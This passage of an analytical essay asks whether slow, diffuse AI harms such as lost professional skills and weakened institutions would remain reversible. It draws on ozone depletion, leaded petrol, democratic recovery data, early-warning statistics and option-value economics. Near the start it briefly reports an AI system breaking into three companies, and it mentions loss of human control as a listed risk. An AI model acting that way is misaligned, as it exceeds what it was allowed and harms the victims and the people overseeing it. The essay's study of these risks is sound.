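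These responses took days or weeks, but the incidents had features that diffuse harm lacks. Each was a distinct event with a known victim, investigators could trace it to a particular model, and the company that owned the model could stop training it without anyone else's agreement. Even so, at least one incident took months to become public. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's AI broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

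More recently, on 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company wanted more time to improve its safeguards. This is some evidence that a company will act on a danger it only anticipates, as Jedlička would predict, though the delay also followed months of incidents across the industry.

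Anthropic took a limited step by agreeing to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help create the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei says only a law could make every company comply with such measures, and he considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

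All of these measures were aimed at AI systems that escape control or improve too quickly, not at lost skills, weaker courts or declining trust. A pause in training might not help with those slower harms, because people would keep using the models that companies had already released. The pauses therefore support the response premise for sudden, attributable harms but barely test it for slow ones.

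### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with waiting for evidence. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The visibility and effectiveness premises may therefore not hold at the same time, because people may be less able to correct a harm once they understand it.

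An early choice can become fixed, as it did with railways. Jedlička recalls that British companies fought a "gauge war" over how far apart the rails should be, until Parliament ended it with the Gauge Act of 1846. Changing the gauge now would mean replacing track, trains and platforms across the country. Early decisions about how to build AI systems, and about who may inspect or alter them, could become just as hard to change. Jedlička adds that some risks become clear only once a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

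The dilemma shows that late control is costly, but not that it is impossible. Britain could still change its railway gauge if it had a strong enough reason. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply if those choices prove mistaken. A hospital that adopts AI might, for example, keep some wards where doctors work without it. But hospitals would have to pay for those wards from the start, when they had the least evidence of needing them. If they didn't, the cost of rebuilding could grow until, as Sahoo fears, no institution would choose to pay it.

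### Ozone depletion and leaded petrol

People have corrected slow, widespread harms long after industries came to depend on their causes. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

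Leaded petrol took much longer. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. In 1925, after several refinery workers had died of lead poisoning, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned, largely correctly, that harm to the public would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anyone recognised the danger.

| | Ozone depletion | Leaded petrol |
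|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1974 | 1925 |
| First national limits in the US | 1978 (4 years later) | 1973 (48 years later) |
| Worldwide phase-out | 2010 for CFCs (36 years later) | 2021 for cars (96 years later) |

The lead industry also contributed to the delay by funding the research of Robert Kehoe, for decades the leading American expert on lead, who maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless. American policy finally changed partly because car makers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. The ozone campaign had advantages from the start because a few large companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, and satellite images of the ozone hole were easy to understand.

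Both cases support all three premises, because people noticed the harm, they responded, and the response worked. But a harm that society can reverse may still be permanent for its victims. Lead, for example, damages children's brains for life. Remedies can also be slow. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and a United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would not return to its 1980 condition until about 2066.

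Luck also played a part. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen pointed out that the chemical industry might have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs, so he thought a catastrophic ozone hole might then have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

The most important difference between CFCs and gradual disempowerment is that CFCs left governments, laboratories and courts intact, while gradual disempowerment damages the means of correction. The institutions that had to correct the harm from CFCs could work as well in 1987 as they had before CFCs were used in spray cans. Lead may have impaired a few regulators, but not enough to stop them from acting. Ozone depletion and lead are also famous partly because they were corrected, so estimating how often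 people correct slow harms in general requires a sample that includes failures.

### How often democracies recover

Declines in democracy meet both requirements better. Leaders who want to escape democratic control usually attack the press, the courts and elections, which are the means of removing them. Researchers have also tried to count every such decline since 1900, whatever its outcome.

The data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of experts rate countries. One of its measures scores electoral democracy from 0 to 1. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) count a decline when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in the first year and at least 0.10 in total. They call it a "democratic turnaround" if a comparably large improvement begins within five years of the decline's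 end. This scale can detect slow damage that a count of democracies would miss, because many more countries slide backwards than lose democracy altogether (Kaufman 2025).

Of the 204 declines that had finished by 2022, 98 (48%) led to turnarounds. The rate was 42% for declines before the mid-1990s and 70% for later ones. In 93% of turnarounds, the country ended within 0.10 of its original score or higher. Nord (2025) updates the total to 102 turnarounds in 198 declines up to 2023 (52%).

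The 70% figure is probably too high because it counts only finished declines. A decline that reverses sharply can count as finished within a year, while one that levels off at the bottom counts only after five years without change, so recent failures are more likely to be left out than recent successes. Another 40 declines were still under way in 2022. If none of them reversed, the recent rate would be 32 out of 86, or 37%.

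A turnaround also needn't produce a democracy. Only 44 of the 98 began in democracies, and many of the others just returned a harsh autocracy to a milder form. V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief *U-turns* covers only declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them, and in 46% it broke down and then returned.

Bianchi and colleagues object that recent returns to democracy rarely last. They count 19 returns before 1994 and 21 after, and call one "enduring" if the country's democracy score falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. By this test, 81.8% of the earlier returns endured but only 10.5% of the later ones. The two later returns that endured were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

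These percentages don't quite match the counts. Two out of 21 is 9.5%, and no whole number out of 19 gives 81.8%. Five of the recent cases also ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Without them, the recent rate is two out of 16, or 12.5%. The test is also strict, since a fall of 0.06 would fail it even though Nord and colleagues wouldn't count a fall that small as a new decline. Even so, the gap between the two periods remains large.

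| Question | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did a decline since 1900 turn around? | 204 finished declines | 98 (48%) |
| Did a decline since the mid-1990s turn around? | 46 finished declines | 32 (70%) |
| The same, if no ongoing decline ever does | 86 declines | 32 (37%) |
| Did a return to democracy since 1994 last five years? | 16 cases old enough to judge | 2 (12.5%) |

Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) concludes that the two teams' findings are more consistent than they seem. The findings seem to conflict because Nord and colleagues ask whether a country regains what it lost, while Bianchi and colleagues ask whether it keeps what it regained.

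Recoveries often fail because the damage outlasts the government that caused it. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to undo his predecessor Mahinda Rajapaksa's concentration of power, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many of the institutions Sirisena wanted to reform. In 2018, Sirisena himself tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister, and the next year Rajapaksa's brother became president. Bianchi and colleagues identify two other common problems: new leaders often like the extra powers they inherit, and foreign governments now give less support to democracy than they did in the 1990s.

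A country can recover democracy even after earlier recoveries have failed. Argentina had three turnarounds between 1950 and 1974, none of which lasted, and then a brutal dictatorship from 1976 to 1983. It has been a democracy ever since. But Bianchi and colleagues fear that each authoritarian episode makes the next recovery less likely.

V-Dem reports that when people successfully reversed a democratic decline, they halted it after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has broken down and then returned to its former level after a decline of more than ten years. Slowness did not help the countries in these long declines, but resistance there may have been weak from the beginning, so the length of the decline may reflect that weakness rather than explain the failure to recover.

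A country that doesn't recover soon after a democratic decline may still recover later. Nord and colleagues exclude any recovery that begins more than five years after a decline ends, so Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 doesn't count as a turnaround, and neither does Ghana's in the 1990s. They cite the dictatorships of Marcos in the Philippines and Pinochet in Chile as examples of durable autocracies, yet both countries became democracies again within two decades. The data show that delay makes a quick recovery unlikely, but they contain no evidence that it makes recovery impossible.

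### What the record leaves out

These declines happened in individual countries, and other countries often helped reverse them. After a worldwide loss, no outside country would be left to help. The number of countries in a turnaround reached 13 in 1944, mostly because Allied armies were freeing Europe from German occupation. V-Dem finds that foreign pressure and support also contributed to many later recoveries, though only where domestic opposition was already strong.

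Ozone depletion was global, and people reversed it without outside help. But one success can't rule out a substantial risk. Even if humanity had faced 20 global slow harms and recovered from all of them, the record would still be compatible with a 14% chance of failure each time, because a risk that high would produce 20 straight recoveries about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

History records no permanent global loss, but this is weak reassurance, as it was for permanent collapse. We would see only recoveries in the past whether such losses were almost impossible or just hadn't happened yet.

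Another weakness of the optimistic argument is that it claims only that slow harms "usually" leave a way back. Suppose AI causes 20 independent slow harms, and each has a 95% chance of leaving a way back. The chance that at least one doesn't is about 64%. The chance of existential catastrophe would be much lower, because most permanent losses would destroy too little of the future's value to be existential. But anyone arguing that slow pathways are safe still has to show that the exceptions would be minor, which a high average rate of recovery doesn't do.

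### Slow compared with what

Calling a harm slow seems to say that people have time to deal with it. Whether they do depends on how long they take. Let L be the number of years from the start of a harm until recovery becomes impossible. Let N be the years people need to notice it, A the years they need to agree on a remedy, and W the years the remedy takes to work. They keep a way back only if

N + A + W < L

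Whether people can reverse a slow decline depends partly on how quickly they remove its cause. Suppose a decline becomes irreversible after 60 years. If people phased out its cause as quickly as they phased out CFCs, they would finish 36 years after the first warning, which would be soon enough if that warning came within the first 24 years. If they moved as slowly as they did with leaded petrol, they would need 96 years and would miss the deadline by decades.

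The same comparison helps explain the ten-year limit that V-Dem found, because ten years includes only about two national elections. A government that controls the press by the first election and the courts by the second has moved faster than voters can respond, even if no single year looks alarming.

AI could shorten L without speeding up society's response. UNN reports that a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI's damage to institutions sped up by the same proportion, a 40-year decline would take about 20 years. A society that needed 30 years to notice the damage, agree on a response and rebuild would have had ten years to spare in the slower decline, but would be about ten years too late in the faster one. The faster decline would still seem slow to the people living through it.

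AI could also speed up the response. It might find patterns of harm in data that would take researchers years to analyse, which would reduce N, and it might help design substitutes, which would reduce W. Other parts of the response are harder to shorten. Elections come every few years, treaties need the consent of rival governments, and new doctors or judges take a decade or more to train. A society can start that training before it knows whether it will need them, which may save more time than noticing the harm a few years sooner.

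## Judging irreversibility in advance

By the time anyone can prove that a loss is permanent, it is too late to prevent it. People who want to keep recovery possible therefore have to judge irreversibility from incomplete evidence and act on that judgment even though it may be wrong.

### What a testable claim states

Nobody can test the claim that AI is "irreversibly eroding medical judgment", because it doesn't specify what doctors would have to regain or by when. A testable version might be that if a country's hospitals lost their AI systems in 2035, their doctors would need more than ten years to match the diagnostic accuracy of doctors in 2020. This version specifies a function (diagnosis), a level (2020 accuracy) and a timescale (ten years), and changing any of them can change whether the loss counts as irreversible. For example, doctors might regain most of their accuracy within a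 year but need a generation to regain the last few per cent.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also defines irreversibility relative to a timescale. According to its fifth assessment report, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), a changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural processes would need significantly longer to undo the change than the system took to reach that state. Most effects of carbon dioxide emissions on the climate are irreversible by this definition because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

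Comparing recovery time with the speed of the change works less well for societies. If a coup takes one day and the regime lasts two years, recovery takes about 730 times as long as the loss, so the coup counts as irreversible, but a 300-year decline followed by a 300-year recovery does not. Slow harms would seem more reversible just because they are slow. The IPCC's definition could also classify one of the best-known environmental recoveries as irreversible, because the Antarctic ozone layer deteriorated for roughly twenty years after 1980 and may not regain its 1980 condition until about 2066. For a slow pathway, stating how many years recovery would take is clearer.

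The phrase "natural processes" also needs a substitute. A climate scientist can ask what would happen if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide and did nothing else. But courts and professions recover only if people rebuild them, so anyone judging whether damage to them is irreversible has to state how hard they assume people would try. Almost nothing is irreversible if humanity makes its best possible effort, while losses that a determined government could repair in five years look permanent if no one makes a special effort. It is more useful to assume the effort people would realistically make once they understood the loss. Analysts who disagree about irreversibility may really disagree about how much effort that would be.

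### Statistical signs of a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change moves a system into a very different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain why lakes, fish stocks and the climate might all show similar warning signs as they approach a tipping point.

Many systems recover more and more slowly from disturbances as they near a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. Similarly, a ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a push, but if the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, until eventually a small push sends it over the edge.

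They can often detect it without disturbing the system, because weather, accidents and other random shocks disturb it all the time. When recovery is slow, this year's state still reflects last year's shocks, so successive measurements become more alike. This likeness is called autocorrelation. Shocks also pile up before earlier ones have faded, which increases the variance, a measure of how widely the system fluctuates. In the simplest model,

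yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + s·εₙ

Here yₙ is how far the system is from its normal state in period n, a is the correlation between one period and the next, s is the typical size of a new shock, and εₙ is a random number with mean zero and variance one. After n periods, a fraction aⁿ of a shock remains, so half the shock is gone after ln(0.5)/ln(a) periods. The variance of y is s²/(1 − a²).

| Correlation between periods (a) | Periods until half a shock is gone | Variance, if s is 1 |
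|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation of a harvested animal population. When the harvest rose from a safe level to one near the tipping point, the correlation went from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) increased almost sixfold. They also cite evidence that autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and that the variance of electrical activity in the brain can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

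Recovery of skills and institutions could slow in the same way. In the simple regrowth model described earlier, where capacity regrows by up to 5% a year, suppose a continuing pressure destroys 2% of it a year. The capacity then recovers half of a small additional loss in about 23 years. At 4% this takes about 69 years, and at 5% the capacity never recovers. If a power company took longer to replace each successive group of engineers who left, that would be a real warning.

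Collecting enough data to detect early warning signals is difficult. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation. Researchers calculate the estimate for a stretch of the record, move the stretch forward, and look for a trend. They commonly make the stretch half as long as the record, so the full record needs 60 to 100 observations. For a capacity measured once a year, that takes 60 to 100 years. Measuring it every month would help little if it changes over decades, because each figure would be nearly the same as the one before.

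### Eight centuries of Pueblo building

One of the few long yearly records of a society comes from the southwestern United States. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used tree rings in old timbers to count how many trees people felled for building each year between about AD 500 and 1300. Building rose and fell sharply five times. After most of these falls, people changed where they settled, how they built and what pottery they made.

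Autocorrelation increased during four of the five periods of growth. The researchers generated 1,000 randomised series for each period, with the same general pattern of fluctuation as the original, and estimated that chance would produce the combined result about 0.4% of the time. Variance also rose. Conditions for growing maize were poor at times in every period, often without any collapse in building, and some droughts that ended a period were milder than earlier ones that people had withstood. This supports the first half of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which a society becomes fragile until a modest shock can end the existing order.

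The study does not support the second half of the claim, that the resulting loss is permanent. Autocorrelation rose before the ends of the first three periods, but people then resumed building in a new style. There was no clear rise before the most lasting break, at the end of the thirteenth century, when all the remaining farmers left the region around present-day Mesa Verde for the south and southeast, and building did not recover. The study attributes their departure largely to outside causes such as drought and pressure from other groups, though it also acknowledges that the last period may have been too short for the method to work.

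The study also shows why a loss of stability need not be bad. It treats the established way of life as a stable state, maintained by elites who benefited from it and by other people who had invested in it or wanted to conform. Declining stability meant that people were becoming more willing to abandon that way of life, which would be good if the established order were a tyranny. An inescapable dictatorship would look extremely stable by these measures, because every protest would fade quickly and leave no trace in the next year's figures. Anyone watching for lock-in would therefore have to look for rising stability, with disturbances to the existing order fading faster over time.

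### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even if warning signals were strongly associated with past collapses, a new signal would not show that a collapse is coming. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares that inference to a mistake made in a California trial in the 1960s. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, which the defendant matched. This figure was not the probability that the defendant was innocent, because other people in a city of millions might match the description too. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

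Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Conditions in the simulations never got worse, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 fell below the threshold by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before these collapses than in the simulations generally. A population well above the threshold tends to return to its normal size, so one that crosses usually does so through a quick run of bad luck. Each low count in that run resembles the last, which raises autocorrelation. A researcher who studied only historical collapses could therefore find apparent warning signs in systems that had never become more fragile.

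The Pueblo study may share this bias, since every period it examined ended in a fall in building. Leaving out the falls themselves does not rule out the bias, because Boettiger and Hastings also cut their data off before each collapse and still found false signals. The bias is probably smaller in the earlier Pueblo periods, where the researchers calculated autocorrelation over 60 years at a time, so a short run of bad luck at the end would have changed the result only slightly.

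A fairer test of early warning signals also includes cases that did not collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tests whether the signals distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapse from those that survive, and reports that they gave beekeepers no warning they could act on. In financial markets, variability rose before every known crash analysed in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, but it also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

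Because collapse is rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 institutions are approaching a tipping point, and a warning signal appears in 80% of those 50 and in 20% of the other 950. The signal then appears in 40 institutions that are in danger and 190 that are not, so an institution that shows it has only about a 17% chance of being in danger. That is more than three times the 5% base rate, so the signal is informative, but most alarms are false.

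Raising the standard for an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more real dangers. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings recommend that researchers plot this trade-off for their own data before relying on any signal. They also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 chance collapses, and this method raised no false alarms. But it depends on having roughly the right model, which nobody has for a whole society.

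In a more encouraging review, *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) examined twenty years of applications and found that most early-warning methods performed well in the majority of case studies. But detecting tipping points that are known to have happened doesn't show how often the same signals appear without a tipping point.

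### Losses that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs when a system gradually becomes less stable. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes distinguish this gradual loss of stability from three other ways a system can cross into a new state. The social examples in the table are only illustrations.

| How the change happens | Possible social example | Slowing down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Stability gradually weakens | Trust in courts declines until one scandal leads people to ignore their rulings | Usually |
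| Random events happen to push the system over | Several narrow election results in a row favour a party that abolishes elections | No |
| Conditions change faster than the system can follow | Employers adopt AI faster than schools can adapt their teaching | Disputed |
| A single large shock | Generals seize power with an army of obedient machines | No |

The dispute concerns the third row, where the problem is the speed of change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down in this case, while Dakos and colleagues say that warnings could appear. This matters for AI because many people worry that it will change society too fast.

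A system can also weaken gradually without showing warning signals. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecosystem models that collapse without the usual signals. Knowing whether to expect a signal requires detailed knowledge of the approaching tipping point, which they note people often gain only after the collapse. In some other models, fluctuations become smaller as the threshold approaches, the opposite of the usual signal. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no tipping point.

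Some slow losses have no tipping point until the end. When a profession loses a skill only because its older members retire, fluctuations don't widen and recovery from disruptions doesn't slow along the way. A count of the people who can still teach the skill would be a better warning than either of these statistics. In a secret lock-in, where a regime is permanent but only its leaders know it, the decisive change happens in one step.

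Even a correct alarm shows only that a change of state may be near, not whether people could reverse it. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues say that similar but weaker signals can precede changes that involve no sudden collapse and need not be hard to reverse. How far conditions must improve to reverse a change also varies. In dry regions, it may take more rain to restore vegetation to bare ground than it would have taken to keep the last patches of plants alive.

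### Testing recovery directly

Researchers can also deliberately disturb a system and measure how it recovers. Scheffer and colleagues point out that such disturbances can be too small to be dangerous. A tax office might switch off its AI for a day each year and record how long the staff take to clear the backlog. If that took two days in 2030 and two weeks in 2035, the office would be losing its ability to recover from a failure. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trust recovery rates from experiments like this more than variance, which can increase simply because the outside world has become more turbulent.

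Clearing a backlog once the AI is running again is still easier than doing without it. A stronger test removes the system for weeks or months and compares people's work with a standard set in advance. Pedersen and colleagues' colonoscopy trial came close to this by measuring how often doctors in Norway found polyps after they stopped using AI. An outage test should also happen without much notice, because managers may otherwise call back retired staff and make the office look better prepared than it is.

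Organisations cannot remove every system for long enough to see a full recovery, so they also have to estimate how long restoration would take. Suppose a benefits office needs 100 caseworkers to decide its claims by hand, and each trained caseworker can train two more every year, so their number triples annually. With 20 left, the office would need about 1.5 years to reach 100. With 10 it would need 2.1 years, and with 5 it would need 2.7. The estimate rises so slowly that managers might feel safe until the last caseworker left, after which recovery would depend on finding a teacher somewhere else. The office should therefore report both the estimated restoration time and the number of people who can still teach the work.

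An institution can more easily revive a skill it has stopped teaching if people elsewhere still teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. The gap lasted less than twenty years, and merchant navy officers kept learning the skill throughout. If every institution in the world had dropped it for sixty years, people would have had to relearn it from books.

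Sahoo had a different worry, that governments could still rebuild human expertise but would never think it worth the money. Estimating the cost of restoration makes that worry easier to assess. If restoring the caseworkers would cost 1% of the office's annual budget, a government might well pay for it after a scandal. If it would cost ten times that budget, the capacity could be lost for practical purposes even though enough teachers remained.

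Skilled people can help only if someone has the power to put them in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for keeping delegation reversible suggest checking whether people still have the right to decide, whether a replacement for the AI exists, and whether some institution can revise the arrangement. Germany met equivalent conditions when it gave up voting machines. In March 2009, its constitutional court ruled that the machines used in the 2005 election were unconstitutional because ordinary citizens could not check the count without technical knowledge. Most Germans had never stopped voting on paper, and the whole country voted that way in the election that September. If every district had used machines for forty years, the court could have made the same ruling, but it would have been much harder to carry out.

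A formal power may be unusable in practice. An official may have the right to overrule an AI system but no time to read its cases, or may expect to be punished if overruling it turns out to be a mistake. One test is to insert a few cases with known errors and see how many the official corrects. A stronger test is for parliament to change a rule the system applies and then check whether the system's decisions change accordingly.

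A successful test in one organisation can mislead, because a hospital practising without AI may still depend on suppliers, insurers and an ambulance service that are using it. The hospital would face a harder task if they lost AI too, and no government is likely to switch off everything at once to find out. Tests are also poor at detecting when competitive pressure would prevent a reversal. Duvenaud's rival states might each be able to replace their AI diplomats with people but refuse to, because whoever did so first would fall behind. Reversing course would then require an agreement between them, and a drill inside one country couldn't show whether they would reach one.

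It is just as easy to read too much into a failed test, since people who cannot restore a function within a year may be able to do it in five. A failed test refutes only a claim about recovery at one level and on one timescale. It is evidence that the loss is permanent only if later tests show recovery taking longer, or if testers can identify something that would prevent recovery altogether. Running the tests also helps to prevent the loss, because staff who practise without AI keep some of their skill.

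### How the EU's code treats harms that are hard to reverse

European rules on AI mention irreversibility but do not require tests of this kind. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, which may create "systemic" risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

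The code lists characteristics that help make a risk systemic. One is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which the code describes as lasting change that is permanent or would take extraordinary effort or resources to repair. Others include harm that happens very fast and harm that sets off further harms. None of these is required, so a risk may be systemic even if people could easily reverse the harm.

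This wording puts a harm that would take ten years and a great deal of money to repair in the same category as one that nobody could ever repair. That is reasonable for deciding which risks a company should examine, since both deserve attention, but it is too coarse for deciding whether a loss could be existential. The code also doesn't specify a period within which repair has to be possible.

Every company that signs the chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, which might include a slow loss of skills or of trust in institutions. But under the code, each developer assesses only its own models, one at a time. If a profession loses its skills over thirty years while using products from a dozen companies, each company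 might find that its own model caused little of the loss. A developer also cannot test whether a country's courts would still work without AI. Governments and the institutions themselves would have to do that.

### The value of waiting to learn

People may have to choose before they can tell whether a loss would be permanent. In 1974, two economics papers independently explained why irreversibility should affect that choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore, and Claude Henry analysed irreversible investments more generally. Both papers showed that people who compare average outcomes as though they could learn nothing more will make irreversible choices too readily.

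Suppose a government is deciding whether to put AI in charge of most public administration. Doing so now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it yields another 50 if it proves harmless, which is 70% likely, or a loss of 100 if it proves harmful, and nobody can then undo it. The expected value of doing so now is 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 15.

If the government waits one period and learns nothing, it gives up the first 10 and faces the same gamble, now worth 5, so expanding immediately looks better. But if it learns while waiting whether the expansion would be harmful, it can expand only if the expansion is harmless. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 50, or 35.

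| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Expand now, with harm irreversible | 15 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 5 |
| Wait and learn whether it is harmful | 35 |
| Expand now, with harm reversible at a cost of 20 | 39 |

The difference of 30 between waiting with and without learning is the value of keeping the option open until the information arrives. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of benefit "quasi-option value". It comes from being able to act on what one learns, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only average outcomes.

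The last row shows how much the decision depends on reversibility. If the government can undo the harm for 20, the expected cost of repair is only 0.3 × 20 = 6, so expanding now is worth 39, which is better than waiting. If undoing the harm costs less than about 33, the government should expand now and repair any damage. If it costs more, the government should wait. Estimates of restoration cost can therefore inform the decision, but they have to include the chance of failure. If the attempt costs 20 but works only 80% of the time, expanding now is worth 33, slightly less than waiting.

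Information is rarely perfect either. If the government's evidence during the wait is right 80% of the time, whether the expansion is harmless or harmful, waiting is worth 22, which is still more than 15. But waiting is the better choice only if the evidence is right at least about 69% of the time, and the record of early-warning statistics doesn't show that they would be that accurate for a whole society.

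The hardest problem is that people may learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, as in Collingridge's dilemma. A government that waits without using AI at all might learn nothing. One possible answer is a trial at a tenth of full scale, which makes the gains and irreversible harms a tenth as large too. If the trial reveals whether full expansion would be harmful, the policy is worth 1 + 35 − 3, or 33. This is almost as good as waiting with perfect information, and far better than expanding everywhere at once.

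Trials can detect some slow harms better than others. A trial could show that officials who use AI lose the ability to decide cases themselves. It would be less likely to show what happens when no office has experienced officials left, because offices outside the trial could still lend some. The trial also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If that takes fifteen years, a two-year trial could make people confident without good reason.

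### What precaution forecloses

In "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that nearly every choice forecloses something, if only because time passes and people cannot spend the same resources twice. Greenhouse gases accumulate for centuries, but money spent on an expensive way of reducing them cannot be recovered either. A rule against all irreversible steps would therefore forbid precautions as well as the risks they are meant to prevent.

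Delaying AI causes irreversible losses of this kind. If an AI system would have found a treatment two years sooner, patients who die in those two years cannot benefit from it. The example above includes such losses in the 10 that the government loses by waiting. If expanding in the first period were worth more than 30, the lost benefits would outweigh the value of what the government could learn. Waiting might also create a new danger, for instance by letting a less careful rival get ahead. If waiting added a 20% chance of a separate permanent loss of 100, it would no longer be better than expanding now.

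Sunstein thinks it is often worth making sacrifices to keep options open when a potential loss is both serious and very hard to undo, provided that people also weigh what the precaution would rule out. Some of what would be lost either way is irreversible, so the comparison depends mainly on the size of each loss. A two-year delay gives up two years of benefits, which may include many saved lives, while a permanent loss of control over institutions could rule out most of what people might do for millions of years.

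Yet very large stakes can also distort the decision. In the example, a government that expects to learn the truth by waiting should expand immediately only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If the irreversible harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the limit would be 0.1%. People can rarely show that a risk to society is that small, so a government that always asked for one more year of evidence might never expand. Its temporary delay would become a permanent ban that nobody had chosen, and society would permanently lose the benefits.

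The form of a precaution affects how many options it closes off. A pause with an expiry date ends unless lawmakers renew it, and a moratorium on one use of AI lets people continue with others. A world authority with the power to stop AI development everywhere would be much harder to undo, because it could use the same power against anyone who later wanted to abolish it. Before creating one, governments could ask who could overrule it, what would replace it, and how long it would take to remove, as they would for an AI system.
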